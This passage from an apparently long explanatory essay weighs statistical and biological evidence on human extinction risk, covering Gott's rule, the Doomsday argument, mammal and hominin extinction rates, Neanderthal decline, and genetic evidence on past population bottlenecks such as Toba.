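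Survivors shouldn't multiply the observed frequency of eruptions by 5.5, because it is already about right. If the chance of an eruption is 50% per period, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11, but it doesn't follow that survivors who find 1 in 11 should believe the chance is 50%. Over 100 periods, the probability of surviving would be about 1 in 10²⁶ if the chance of an eruption per period were 50%, and about 1 in 5,000 if it were 1 in 11. The long survival therefore lowers the estimate by as much as the missing eruptions raise it.

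A defender of the shadow can answer that the universe may contain so many planets that somebody will find a 200,000-year record at almost any extinction rate. Learning that somebody has found one would then tell us nothing about that rate. Thomas's side can reply that we know, more specifically, that this planet has such a record. Whether that counts as extra evidence depends on how people should reason about who and where they are. Thomas accepts that this is disputed and that his conclusion depends on it. His argument seems the better one, because in ordinary life nobody discards a specific fact and keeps only the vaguer fact that follows from it.

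The dispute makes little difference to the bound. If Thomas is right, the bound needs no correction, and if he is wrong, the correction is still less than a factor of two unless early observers were almost impossible. The dispute matters a little more for the 280 or so failed doomsday predictions. On Thomas's view, our survival counts as evidence even though nobody could have listed a successful prediction. But the bound already uses that survival, and a predicted date for a god's return adds no further evidence.

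### Gott's rule

Some arguments go further and predict when humans will die out from nothing but our place in time. They name no cause of death.

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott estimated how long humanity will last from how long it has already existed. He assumed that we observe things at no special moment in their lifetimes, which gives a 95% chance that we are seeing any one of them in the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of that middle part, 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of it, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. For a species that is 200,000 years old, this gives a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

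Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports testing the rule on other things. It was right for 295 of the 312 world leaders whose cases had been decided, or about 95%. Of the 44 New York plays and musicals that were running when his first paper appeared, 40 had closed, and the rule was right for all 40.

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, replies that such results are trivial. If you catch a large group of things at random moments, about 95% of them will be in the middle 95% of their lifetimes, but it doesn't follow that the rule works for one particular thing whose age you know. Gott himself expects the rule to succeed for a mixed group of 24 dogs but says that nobody should apply it to just the youngest or the oldest. Yet anyone who knows a dog's age can tell whether it is young or old. The rule gives a 14-year-old dog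 an even chance of reaching 28, which is far too high.

Caves shows that once you know something's age, your forecast of how long it will last comes entirely from what you already believed about the lifetimes of such things, after ruling out lifetimes shorter than that age. He would use Gott's rule only for something with no known timescale. Gott agrees that statistics on similar cases are better where they exist, but says that nobody has any for other intelligent species. Statistics do exist for other mammals, but Gott's rule cannot settle whether humans belong in that reference class.

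Even if we accept the rule, it implies a very low risk of near-term human extinction. Under the rule, the chance that something will end within the next *x* years is *x* divided by (*x* + its present age). For humans, taking our present age as 200,000 years, the chance for the next century is 100/200,100, or 0.05%.

The estimated chance of extinction is much higher if we count births instead of years. Bostrom says in *The Doomsday Argument* that Gott's argument has to count births, because the population has grown so much that a randomly chosen human is more likely to live in a period when the population is large. About 60 billion people have been born so far. If the population settles at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 150 million births a year and 15 billion in the next century. The rule then gives a chance of 15/75, or 20%, that the last birth comes within the century.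 Although the dangers are the same, this is 400 times the earlier figure.

### The Doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of a more careful argument from birth order, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Unlike Gott's rule, it starts from a prior.

Bostrom gives an example with two possibilities. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose the other evidence gives the smaller total a probability of 5%, so the odds are 1 to 19. Now you take into account that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you can treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having exactly that place is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, and the odds become

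(1 to 19) × 1,000 = 1,000 to 19,

which is a probability of about 98%.

The arithmetic that raises the probability of doom from 5% to 98% is sound, even though it uses no new information about asteroids or weapons. Doom in this sense is also less immediate than it sounds. With 60 billion people already born, the smaller total of 200 billion leaves room for another 140 billion, which would take more than 900 years at 150 million births a year.

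The argument assumes that you know which group you are a random member of. You could count yourself among *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo* or all mammals, and critics have long objected that the answer depends on this choice. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that the answers don't conflict because they are about different totals. A wider group has more past members and more predicted future ones, but that prediction applies only to the wider group. This still leaves a difficulty if our distant descendants change so much that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*, because the total would then stop growing without anybody dying early.

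Brewer and colleagues accept the argument's basic step, which divides the probability of each total *N* by *N*, but they think its effect is modest where other evidence is strong. Their example is the last person alive after a calamity. By the same logic, she should lean towards thinking that few people had ever lived, but she would know far too much about the past for this to sway her.

Another reply is the *self-indication assumption*, the assumption that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Gott borrows an example from Harold Jeffreys in which a traveller arrives in a strange town and sees a tram numbered 100. The traveller is ten times more likely to see that tram in a town with 200 trams than in one with 2,000, so he should lean towards the smaller town. Now suppose this is the traveller's home town. Larger towns have more natives, so if the number of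 trams is proportional to population, he is ten times more likely to come from the larger town. The two factors cancel, and he learns from the tram only that the town has at least 100 of them.

In Bostrom's example, the self-indication assumption makes the larger total 1,000 times more probable relative to the smaller one. This cancels the 1,000-fold reduction from your birth number, so the 98% falls back to 5%.

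Anyone who accepts the assumption should be almost certain that the universe is full of observers before any astronomer has looked. Philosophers call this the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. Brewer and colleagues show the same fault in a related method, which lets a woman who has spent her whole life in a cell conclude with 99.9% confidence that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

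*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) rejects this cancellation. It argues that giving more weight to populous universes does not cancel the argument once we consider how observers are spread through space, and it puts the risk of a global catastrophe at more than 0.2% a year, which would be at least 18% over a century. But it concedes that the argument limits only the number of future people, so a falling birth rate would let humanity last much longer. If births fell to 10 million a year, Bostrom's remaining 140 billion people would take 14,000 years to be born.

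In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) avoids the choice between these assumptions by defending a version of the principle that people should match their beliefs to the chances they know. If you knew from astronomers that the chance of a deadly impact this century was one in a million, you should believe one in a million, however many people were born before you.

Even if the Doomsday argument is valid, it does little to support a confident claim of extinction, because it only multiplies the prior odds. If the smaller total starts at a probability of 0.01% instead of 5%, the same factor of 1,000 raises it to about 9%. The factor also depends on the choice of 200 trillion as the alternative total. With 400 billion, it would be 2. Leslie himself stressed that the argument shifts a probability without showing that doom will come soon, and he hoped it would persuade people to take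 more care.

The multiplication also raises the probability of early extinction by the same factor whether the cause is an asteroid, disease or machines. Someone who wants to put 90% on one of these causes still has to show that it was already far more probable than the rest, and a birth number provides no evidence of that.

### Dangers that are new or growing

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound applies only to causes that have stayed constant or weakened, and some natural dangers may have grown worse. The risk researcher Seth Baum has objected that the bound leaves out how old dangers interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. An eruption that foragers could survive by moving elsewhere might now cut off the fuel, fertiliser and shipping on which billions of people depend. A minor asteroid impact could look like a nuclear attack and provoke a real one, and aircraft can carry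 a disease to every continent within days.

Baum's point applies more strongly to collapse than to extinction. Fragile supply chains would make a disaster deadlier for city dwellers, but extinction also requires the death of people who hardly rely on those chains. Some natural risks have also fallen, because far more people live in far more places than 200,000 years ago.

The bound is still useful here because it shows how much a danger must have grown for a claim about it to be true. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the claim that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. For that to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 if one trusts the record of the whole genus. A 90% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, means about 2.3% a year. Anyone who claims that a natural danger is this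 likely to end humanity has to explain what made the risk more than 300 times higher than even the most cautious bound allows.

Human-made dangers have no long survival record from which to estimate their risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that these risks are much larger than the natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, and if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on the annual natural risk. Kennedy's odds and the 1-in-1,000 figure are both guesses, the second chosen only for illustration, but nothing in the previous 200,000 years contradicts them.

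Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With *t* = 81 in the formula, a factor of 10 rules out only extinction rates above 2.8% a year. At that rate, humanity would have a 94% chance of dying out within a century. For a technology that nobody has built yet, *t* is zero, so humanity's survival so far doesn't rule out any extinction rate.

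## What the extinction of other species shows

About four billion species have evolved in the last 3.5 billion years, and some 99% of them are extinct, according to *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, 2011). People often cite the 99% figure as if it made human extinction likely soon.

We can't work out how quickly species die out from the share that are extinct, just as we can't work out a healthy 30-year-old's chance of dying this year from the fact that most people who have ever lived are dead. If the number of living species had always stayed about the same, over 99% of all species would be extinct by now whether they lasted 100,000 years or 10 million years on average. But a species' chance of dying out in the next century would be about 0.1% with the shorter lifetime and 0.001% with the longer one.

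### Extinction rates for mammals

Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). They count the extinctions in a group and divide by the total years its species were alive, in millions. If 1,000 species live for 1,000 years, that makes a million species-years, so one extinction among them is a rate of 1 E/MSY. In the last 500 years, 80 of 5,570 mammal species died out, which is about 29 E/MSY. People caused most of those losses, so biologists look further back for the natural, or "background", rate. Their estimates of the background rate for mammals differ by a factor of nearly 80.

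Barnosky and colleagues got the highest estimate of the fossil extinction rate, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), from a database of fossil mammals from the last 66 million years. They divided that time into periods of at least a million years and counted how many species disappeared in each. They chose a method that gives a high fossil rate to avoid exaggerating the contrast with today's losses.

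Other fossil techniques give about 0.4 E/MSY. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take that figure from a 1996 analysis by the palaeontologists Foote and Raup, which allows for gaps in the fossil record. These gaps make species look shorter-lived than they were, because the oldest and youngest fossils found rarely date from a species' first and last years.

The lowest estimate, 0.023 E/MSY, comes from family trees, which biologists build by comparing the DNA of living species to work out when their lines split. These trees leave out extinct species, but extinction still affects their shape, because young branches are unusually common when extinction has had little time to remove them. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, used many trees of land plants and animals and got typical rates between 0.023 and 0.135 E/MSY. Critics doubt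 that a tree of survivors can show how many other species died out, but in simulations by De Vos and colleagues, the errors in single trees partly cancelled out across large sets.

| Source of the estimate | E/MSY | Average lifetime of a species | Chance of extinction in a century | Chance in 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fossils, with a method that favours a high rate | 1.8 | 560,000 years | 0.018% | 1.8% |
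| Fossils, allowing for gaps | 0.4 | 2.5 million years | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| Family trees | 0.023 | 43 million years | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

The middle estimate seems the best supported. In *Temporal ranges and ancestry in the hominin fossil record*, Robinson, Campbell and colleagues (2018) report that most studies of fossil mammals find that species last 2 to 4 million years on average, which implies a rate of 0.25 to 0.5 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY).

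For a confident claim about this century, the choice of estimate hardly matters. A 90% chance of extinction in 100 years requires a rate of about 23,000 E/MSY, nearly 13,000 times the highest estimate in the table. Even if the rate of the last 500 years, 29 E/MSY, applied to humans, the chance of human extinction would be only 0.3% per century.

These averages hide short bursts of extinction. When Barnosky and colleagues measured mammal extinctions over periods of less than 1,000 years, the most common rate was zero, and a few periods had rates far above the average. The long-term rate is therefore a fair starting point when a forecaster knows nothing special about a century, but a poor guide if that century has a new danger.

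### Whether a species can be overdue

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that extinction risk hardly depends on how long a group has already existed, so the 300,000-year age of our species gives little reason to think it must be near its end. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (Žliobaitė, 2024) explains the test, which plots the share of species that reach each age on a logarithmic scale. The line is straight if the risk is constant and gets steeper with age if older species are more likely to die out.

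Van Valen's explanation was that a species' rivals keep evolving too, so it never gets permanently ahead of them. Earlier researchers had tested the rule on mammal families and genera. Žliobaitė tested it on individual species and found nearly straight lines for all six of the largest mammal orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates. This evidence suggests that a species' risk of extinction does not rise with its age.

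Fossil sea creatures are one exception to the rule, because their older genera survived better than young ones. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, reproduced this pattern with a model in which every genus starts with a fixed toughness and needs some luck to survive each crisis. Fragile genera die early, so the old ones are mostly tough. Letting genera grow tougher with age did not improve the fit. If humans are similar, our long survival suggests that we were fairly tough from the start, rather than that we have become safer.

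Insects show the opposite pattern in one period. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (2022) found that a lineage's age did not affect its risk of extinction in stable times, but that older lineages were more likely to die out in the crisis about 252 million years ago.

Hominins may also be an exception, because in Žliobaitė's data a hominin species' risk of extinction seems to rise with its age. But the data cover few species, and the effect weakens when researchers treat similar fossils as one species.

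### Other hominins and the Neanderthals

Hominin species did not last as long as most mammal species. Robinson and colleagues took the first and last known dates of 20 hominin species, leaving out those known from a single site, and found that they lasted about 500,000 years on average. Merging species that many researchers regard as the same raises the average to 620,000 years, and the median is close to that. Allowing for errors in the dates raises the average to 970,000 years. *Homo erectus* lasted longest, at about 1.8 million years.

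An average species lifespan of 620,000 years corresponds to 1.6 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), or a 0.016% chance of extinction per century. At a constant rate, humans would have another 620,000 years ahead of them on average. Subtracting the 300,000 years we have already existed, to get 320,000, would be a mistake because a constant rate does not depend on a species' age.

The lifetimes are rough estimates, and they probably make hominins look more prone to extinction than they were. Robinson and colleagues suspect that even their highest average is too low, because hominin fossils are rare. Their list gives the Neanderthals only 90,000 years, while *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates them from at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago.

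Some of the listed species may also have disappeared without dying out. A whole population can change so much over time that palaeontologists give its later members a new name, and the old species then disappears from the fossil record even though its descendants live on. *Australopithecus anamensis* may have turned into *Australopithecus afarensis* in this way, although some researchers now question this.

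The Neanderthals are the best-studied case, and nobody is sure why they went extinct. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, counted over a dozen serious hypotheses and asked 216 respondents, most of them active researchers, to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Small population size scored 4.4, the only score above 4. Climate and the social advantages of modern humans each scored 3.2, and the cognitive advantages of modern humans scored 2.2. About 30% of respondents answered "don't know" on epidemics.

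A small population can die out because relatives interbreed, because adults fail to find mates, or because of an unlucky run of births and deaths. The models in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) suggest that these effects alone might have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

Newer evidence has weakened some explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction, but no single explanation clearly fits best. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France and found that harmful mutations had not built up over time, so a slow genetic decline was probably not the main cause. A simple loss of habitat also fits poorly, because *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds that the area suitable for Neanderthals was stable or growing while their numbers fell. Climate could still have done harm by trapping scattered groups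 in the wrong places.

Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated that small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years. This result requires neither a catastrophe nor an advantage for either group.

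The DNA evidence does not fit this model well. If modern humans kept joining Neanderthal groups, some late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 studied so far did. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with DNA older than 40,000 years had Neanderthal ancestry. This may be because children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans.

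The Neanderthals are an awkward precedent for a claim of human extinction. They no longer exist as a separate people, but some of them have living descendants, whereas human extinction would leave none.

### Traits that make extinction more or less likely

Extinction risk may depend little on a species' age, but it does depend on how the species lives. Humans have some traits that protect a species and some that endanger it.

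A wide geographic range is the clearest protection against extinction. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (2026) found that a small range was the most reliable sign that a mammal was in danger, and Žliobaitė cites earlier work that also found lower risk in widespread species. Humans live on every continent, so a regional disaster cannot reach all of them.

Large numbers should also help a species survive, because a rare species can die out through bad luck alone, but they don't guarantee survival. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* (2023) found that abundance did not protect marine plankton from extinction. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in the early 19th century, and the last one died in 1914 after decades of hunting and forest clearance.

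A varied diet is another advantage. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations* (2018) compared extinct members of the dog family in North America and found that species with specialised diets tended not to last as long. Humans can eat almost anything that other mammals eat, and cooking makes more foods edible.

*Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues, 2026) covers 210 species that lived at some time in the last 130,000 years. Over that whole period, species were more likely to die out if they had large bodies, long generations, meat-based diets or small brains. Humans' large bodies and generations of more than 20 years therefore point to a higher risk, although humans also have large brains.

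Some of these results vary by period and place. When Schowanek and colleagues looked only at recent local losses, large species and slow breeders survived better, perhaps because most of the data came from protected areas. In Nigeria, heavier species were at lower risk, but slow breeders were still at higher risk, as were species with large brains.

A trait probably protects a species against only some dangers. Hunters often prefer large animals, and slow breeders cannot replace the losses quickly, but a large body might not make much difference in an epidemic. A forecaster who wants to adjust the mammal extinction rate for human traits therefore needs to know which danger the adjustment is for.

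Other hominin species were short-lived, which might be a reason to raise the estimate of our own extinction risk. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* (2025) reviews the few studies that test whether groups with high extinction rates in the past are at higher risk today, and most of these studies find that they are. But the studies concern groups such as corals, and Neanderthals are a poor comparison because the trait experts blame most for their extinction is their small population. There were probably only a few thousand of them, compared with more than eight billion of us.

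### What killed the species that died

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues attribute many ordinary extinctions to slow changes in the environment, evolutionary arms races with other species, and local competition. In recent centuries people have been the main cause of extinctions. They were more capable newcomers in most of the places where they settled, and they have cleared habitats, hunted animals, and brought in foreign species and diseases.

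Mass extinctions are much rarer. Barnosky and colleagues define them strictly, as the loss of more than 75% of species within a geologically short time, and this has happened only five times in about 540 million years.

| Mass extinction | Species lost | Proposed causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordovician, 443 million years ago | 86% | Repeated ice ages, rising and falling seas, changes in air and ocean chemistry |
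| Devonian, 359 million years ago | 75% | Cooling followed by warming, seas short of oxygen, perhaps asteroid impacts |
| Permian, 251 million years ago | 96% | Eruptions in Siberia, warming, acid seas short of oxygen, perhaps an impact |
| Triassic, 200 million years ago | 80% | Eruptions around the central Atlantic, warming, seas in which shells could not form properly |
| Cretaceous, 65 million years ago | 76% | An asteroid impact in Mexico, perhaps after eruptions in India had weakened many species |

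Researchers still argue about how much each cause contributed, even for extinctions they have studied for decades. This is one more reason not to demand a complete explanation with every forecast of extinction. Someone who predicted 50,000 years ago that the Neanderthals would die out within 10,000 years would have been right, but could hardly have named the cause, which experts still dispute even with bones and DNA to study.

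But a forecaster who can't identify a cause can rely only on the record. At the average hominin rate, the Neanderthals had about a 1.6% chance of disappearing in those 10,000 years. To justify a forecast of 90%, the forecaster would have needed to know something specific about the Neanderthals, such as how few of them there were.

The disputes are also mostly about which of several plausible causes was responsible. A claim is weaker when nobody can describe even one plausible cause.

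### Two arguments from the fate of other species

Gee, who published a book on human decline in 2025, forecasts human extinction within 10,000 years based partly on the fate of other species, but their record doesn't support that timescale. At the highest mammal extinction rate, the chance of extinction within 10,000 years is 1.8%. A 90% chance would require a rate almost 130 times higher.

Gee also gives reasons specific to humans, including low genetic diversity and falling birth rates, and nearly all the support for his date has to come from them. Low diversity is not a strong reason. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that a late Neanderthal had much less genetic variation than people have today, and Neanderthals lasted almost 400,000 years.

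Falling birth rates are more serious, because they could end humanity without any disaster. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be nearly 30% smaller than the last, and eight billion people would fall to almost nobody in about 70 generations, or roughly 2,000 years. But the birth rate would have to stay low in every group for all that time. If one group kept having enough children to grow, its descendants would eventually make up most of the population, and the decline would stop.

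In Do the Math's *Is the 6ME Hyperbole?* (2025), the physicist Tom Murphy argues that industrial civilisation, if it continues, will cause a sixth mass extinction ("6ME") and that humans will not survive it. He accepts that it has not happened yet. By the estimates he cites, 1–10% of species may already be gone, and the figure may reach 13–27% by 2100. He expects further losses as species that depend on the lost ones die out too. Barnosky and colleagues give this part of the argument some support, since they find that losses could reach 75% within a few centuries if nobody reduces the current threats.

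The inference from a mass extinction to human extinction relies only on the reference class. Murphy writes "I take it as given" that large, hungry mammals like humans would not be among the survivors. If a mass extinction killed 75% of species at random, any one species would have a 75% chance of dying out, which is too low for a confident claim. Murphy could reply that large animals do worse than average. Hardly any four-limbed animals heavier than about 25 kg survived the Cretaceous extinction, apart from some crocodilians and turtles. But none of those animals could store grain, grow food under shelter or move to another continent on purpose, so their extinction is weak evidence that humans would die out too.

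Humans are also causing the present losses, whereas the dinosaurs did not cause the asteroid impact that killed them. Murphy warns that billions of starving people might eat anything larger than a mouse, and that the damage may already be too great to stop. Yet he doubts that the mass extinction would continue if humans suddenly disappeared. If he is right about that, the pressure on other species should ease as human numbers fall, long before the last people are in danger.

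## What past population bottlenecks show

The survival calculations so far would count a year in which all but a few thousand people died the same as a year in which nothing happened. Researchers have argued for two near-extinctions in particular, one after the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, and one that began about 930,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* existed. The evidence for both comes largely from the DNA of living people.

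### How geneticists estimate past population size

Everyone has two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent. In any given stretch, both copies descend from the DNA of a single ancestor, and mutations since then have made them differ. Geneticists can estimate when that ancestor lived by counting the differences. At commonly used mutation rates, two copies that last shared an ancestor 900,000 years ago differ at about one DNA letter in 1,300.

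Two lines of descent, traced back in time, tend to meet sooner in a small population. An idealised population of *N* breeding individuals has 2*N* copies of each stretch of DNA, so the chance that two lines meet in the previous generation is 1/(2*N*). That chance is 1 in 20,000 for 10,000 individuals and 1 in 2,560 for 1,280. If unusually many stretches trace back to ancestors from the same period, the population was probably small then. Peede, Cousins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Just Ne Ne-more* that DNA from just one person can be enough to detect this, because parents' DNA is reshuffled in every generation, so different stretches have different ancestors.

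The *N* in this calculation is the effective population size, and it can be far from the head count. It leaves out children, and it shrinks when a few people have most of the offspring. If 10 men father all the children of 500 women, the standard formula gives an effective size of

4 × 10 × 500 / (10 + 500) = 39,

although the group has 510 parents. Dividing a population has the opposite effect. Lines in separate groups can't meet until somebody moves between them, so the effective size looks larger. The estimate also misses any population that left no living descendants, however many people it had.

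### Toba

Toba's eruption was about a thousand times larger than Mount Pinatubo's in 1991. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that it caused a volcanic winter and helped bring on about 1,000 years of severe cold, which killed most humans outside a few tropical refuges. Accounts of his proposal often put the number of survivors at 3,000 to 10,000. Such a collapse would explain why people today are so genetically similar.

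Sediments from Lake Malawi in south-eastern Africa weakened the Toba hypothesis. In the 2010s researchers found the volcano's ash there, but no sign of severe cooling and little change in the lowland plants around the lake. Each sample covered several years, however, so the researchers could have missed a short disaster.

Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, filled that gap with mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where a dark layer and a light layer form each year. The light layers consist mostly of diatoms, a kind of algae, and are thicker when cool, dry weather stirs the lake. One thick light layer lies just above the Toba ash, and then the layers become thinner again. Park and colleagues conclude that the drought after the eruption lasted less than two years and that the region probably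 cooled by no more than about 0.5°C. The region's climate naturally varied at least as much in the surrounding 450 years. One lake can't show what happened everywhere, and they accept that people under thick ash in parts of India may have fared worse.

Archaeologists have also found microscopic glass from Toba at two sites on the South African coast, where people went on living after the eruption. Other apes survived the eruption too. Orangutans still live on Sumatra, where Toba erupted, and have more genetic variation there than on Borneo.

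The pattern of genetic decline also doesn't seem to fit a single worldwide disaster. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* estimates how far the effective population size of four groups fell between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The ancestors of Europeans and Asians fell to 8–9% of their earlier peak and those of the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, but those of the Khoisan of southern Africa fell only to 74%. The small size of the groups that left Africa can explain much of the difference. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2025) uses DNA from ancient skeletons and suggests a larger decline in the south, from an effective size of about 30,000 to 10,000. But that decline began before Toba erupted and took tens of thousands of years.

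Some researchers still think Toba could have caused a bottleneck. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba’s last volcanic activity* leaves that possibility open and suggests that the main eruptions were spread over about 10,000 years. But the claim that Toba affected human numbers somewhere is much weaker than the claim that it nearly drove humans extinct, which now has little support.

### The bottleneck of 930,000 years ago

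In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu, Hao and colleagues used the DNA of 3,154 living people to infer that our ancestral population had only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago.

The FitCoal method starts by counting how many genetic variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on. Different population histories should produce different counts, and FitCoal searches for the history whose expected counts best match the observed ones.

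A bottleneck this long would have greatly changed our ancestry. At 24 years a generation, 117,000 years is 4,875 generations. The chance that two lines of descent go back through all of them without reaching a common ancestor is e^(−4,875/2,560), or about 15%, compared with 78% in a population of 10,000.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, noticed that Hu and colleagues had found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others. That is very strange, because all these people's ancestors belonged to the same population 900,000 years ago. Deng and colleagues then built a history with only a mild decline that produces nearly the same tally. When they gave FitCoal that tally, it inferred a sharp bottleneck that wasn't there. Two other methods, using DNA simulated from the same history, came much closer to the true population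 sizes.

Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a population history with the bottleneck fits the real data worse than one without it. Gutenkunst (2026), in *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, reports that a recent analysis combining three kinds of genetic evidence found little support for a dramatic ancient bottleneck.

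Hu's team replied in 2026. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, FitCoal detected a severe bottleneck in data the team had simulated, but the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their milder history did not. The team also reported no significant difference between the bottlenecks in African and non-African populations, and pointed to a shortage of African fossils from the period.

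The simulation shows that FitCoal can detect a real bottleneck, but it doesn't address the criticism that FitCoal also reports false ones. Gutenkunst says the team blames those false reports on details of Deng's test, so the dispute remains open. The fossils are weak evidence either way. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer says that if the climate had been disastrous worldwide, he would expect a gap in the fossil record everywhere, not mainly in Africa.

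A further problem is that FitCoal treats our ancestors as one well-mixed population. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) instead fitted a history in which two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago. One provided about 80% of our ancestry and the other about 20%. This history fits the DNA much better than a single population does.

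Their model still has a severe bottleneck, but it comes just after the split and affects only the first population. The second had an effective size of about 39,000. If the first had died out, the second would still have been alive, so a real bottleneck in our ancestry does not necessarily mean that all humans nearly went extinct. Gutenkunst warns that researchers have not yet tested all the rival histories on the same data, so this history may change too.

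### How few people are enough

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a stated chance of lasting for a stated time, such as a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the risk is constant, that means an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year. A smaller population has a higher risk but may still survive.

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested an effective population size of 50 to limit inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough variation for a species to adapt. In wild animals the effective size is often only about a tenth of the total population, so an effective size of 500 may require 5,000 animals. In 2007 the ecologist Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed estimates of the minimum viable population for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals.

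Estimates of how many people a population needs to survive depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Several come from studies of crews for multi-generation space voyages. The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin calculated that 98 people could be enough if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000, partly to allow for a disaster on the way. Neither figure shows whether a group could feed itself after a catastrophe on Earth.

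Small populations can last a long time. *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck* (Chan, Anderson and Hadly, 2006) describes a burrowing rodent in Patagonia whose effective population fell from about 95,000 females to fewer than 300, but which survived for at least another 2,000 years. Numbers can also recover before health does. Northern elephant seals have grown from near extinction to more than 200,000, but Nautilus' *Koalas Recover Genetic Diversity as Populations Expand* (2026) notes that they continued to breed and feed less successfully.

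*Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* estimates that the ancestors of Ashkenazi Jews had an effective size of about 1,560 for some 500 years before growing exponentially. This shows that a group with an effective size this small can avoid ruinous genetic damage, but not that it could have survived alone, because these communities lived and traded among much larger populations.

Two islands off Australia offer a better test. Rising seas separated Tasmania from the mainland more than 10,000 years ago. A few thousand people lived there, apparently without outside contact, until Europeans arrived. The rising water also cut off the much smaller Flinders Island, which could probably support a few hundred people at most. Archaeologists have found no sign of anyone living there after about 4,500 years ago. Nobody knows why, although drought is one possibility.

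The comparison suggests that a few thousand people can survive in isolation for a very long time, while a few hundred may not. But the Tasmanians' numbers did not protect them from new dangers. After British colonists arrived in 1803, violence and disease killed most of them within a few decades, though Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from survivors.

### What a near miss would change

A real near miss would show that something could nearly wipe out the humans of the time, which would raise the estimated risk for people like them. But it would also show that the few who remained could recover.

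The higher risk applies mainly to small populations in one region. If all our ancestors lived in one part of Africa, a single long drought could have reached every group. A regional drought could not reach all eight billion people alive today, who are spread over every continent. To reduce them to 10,000, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one person in 800,000.

The evidence of recovery is more relevant today. If Hu and colleagues are right, a population with about 1,280 breeding individuals lasted 117,000 years. By the same formula as before, an extinction rate of 1 in 51,000 a year would have made that ten times less probable than it would be at a negligible rate. Even such a small population would then probably have had less than a 0.2% chance of dying out in a given century. (The observer selection effect matters here too, since we descend from the people who survived.)

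That recovery is a guide only if the survivors can find one another and feed themselves, and if whatever killed everyone else has stopped. Ten thousand people scattered in groups of 20 would be more like the population of Flinders Island than that of Tasmania.

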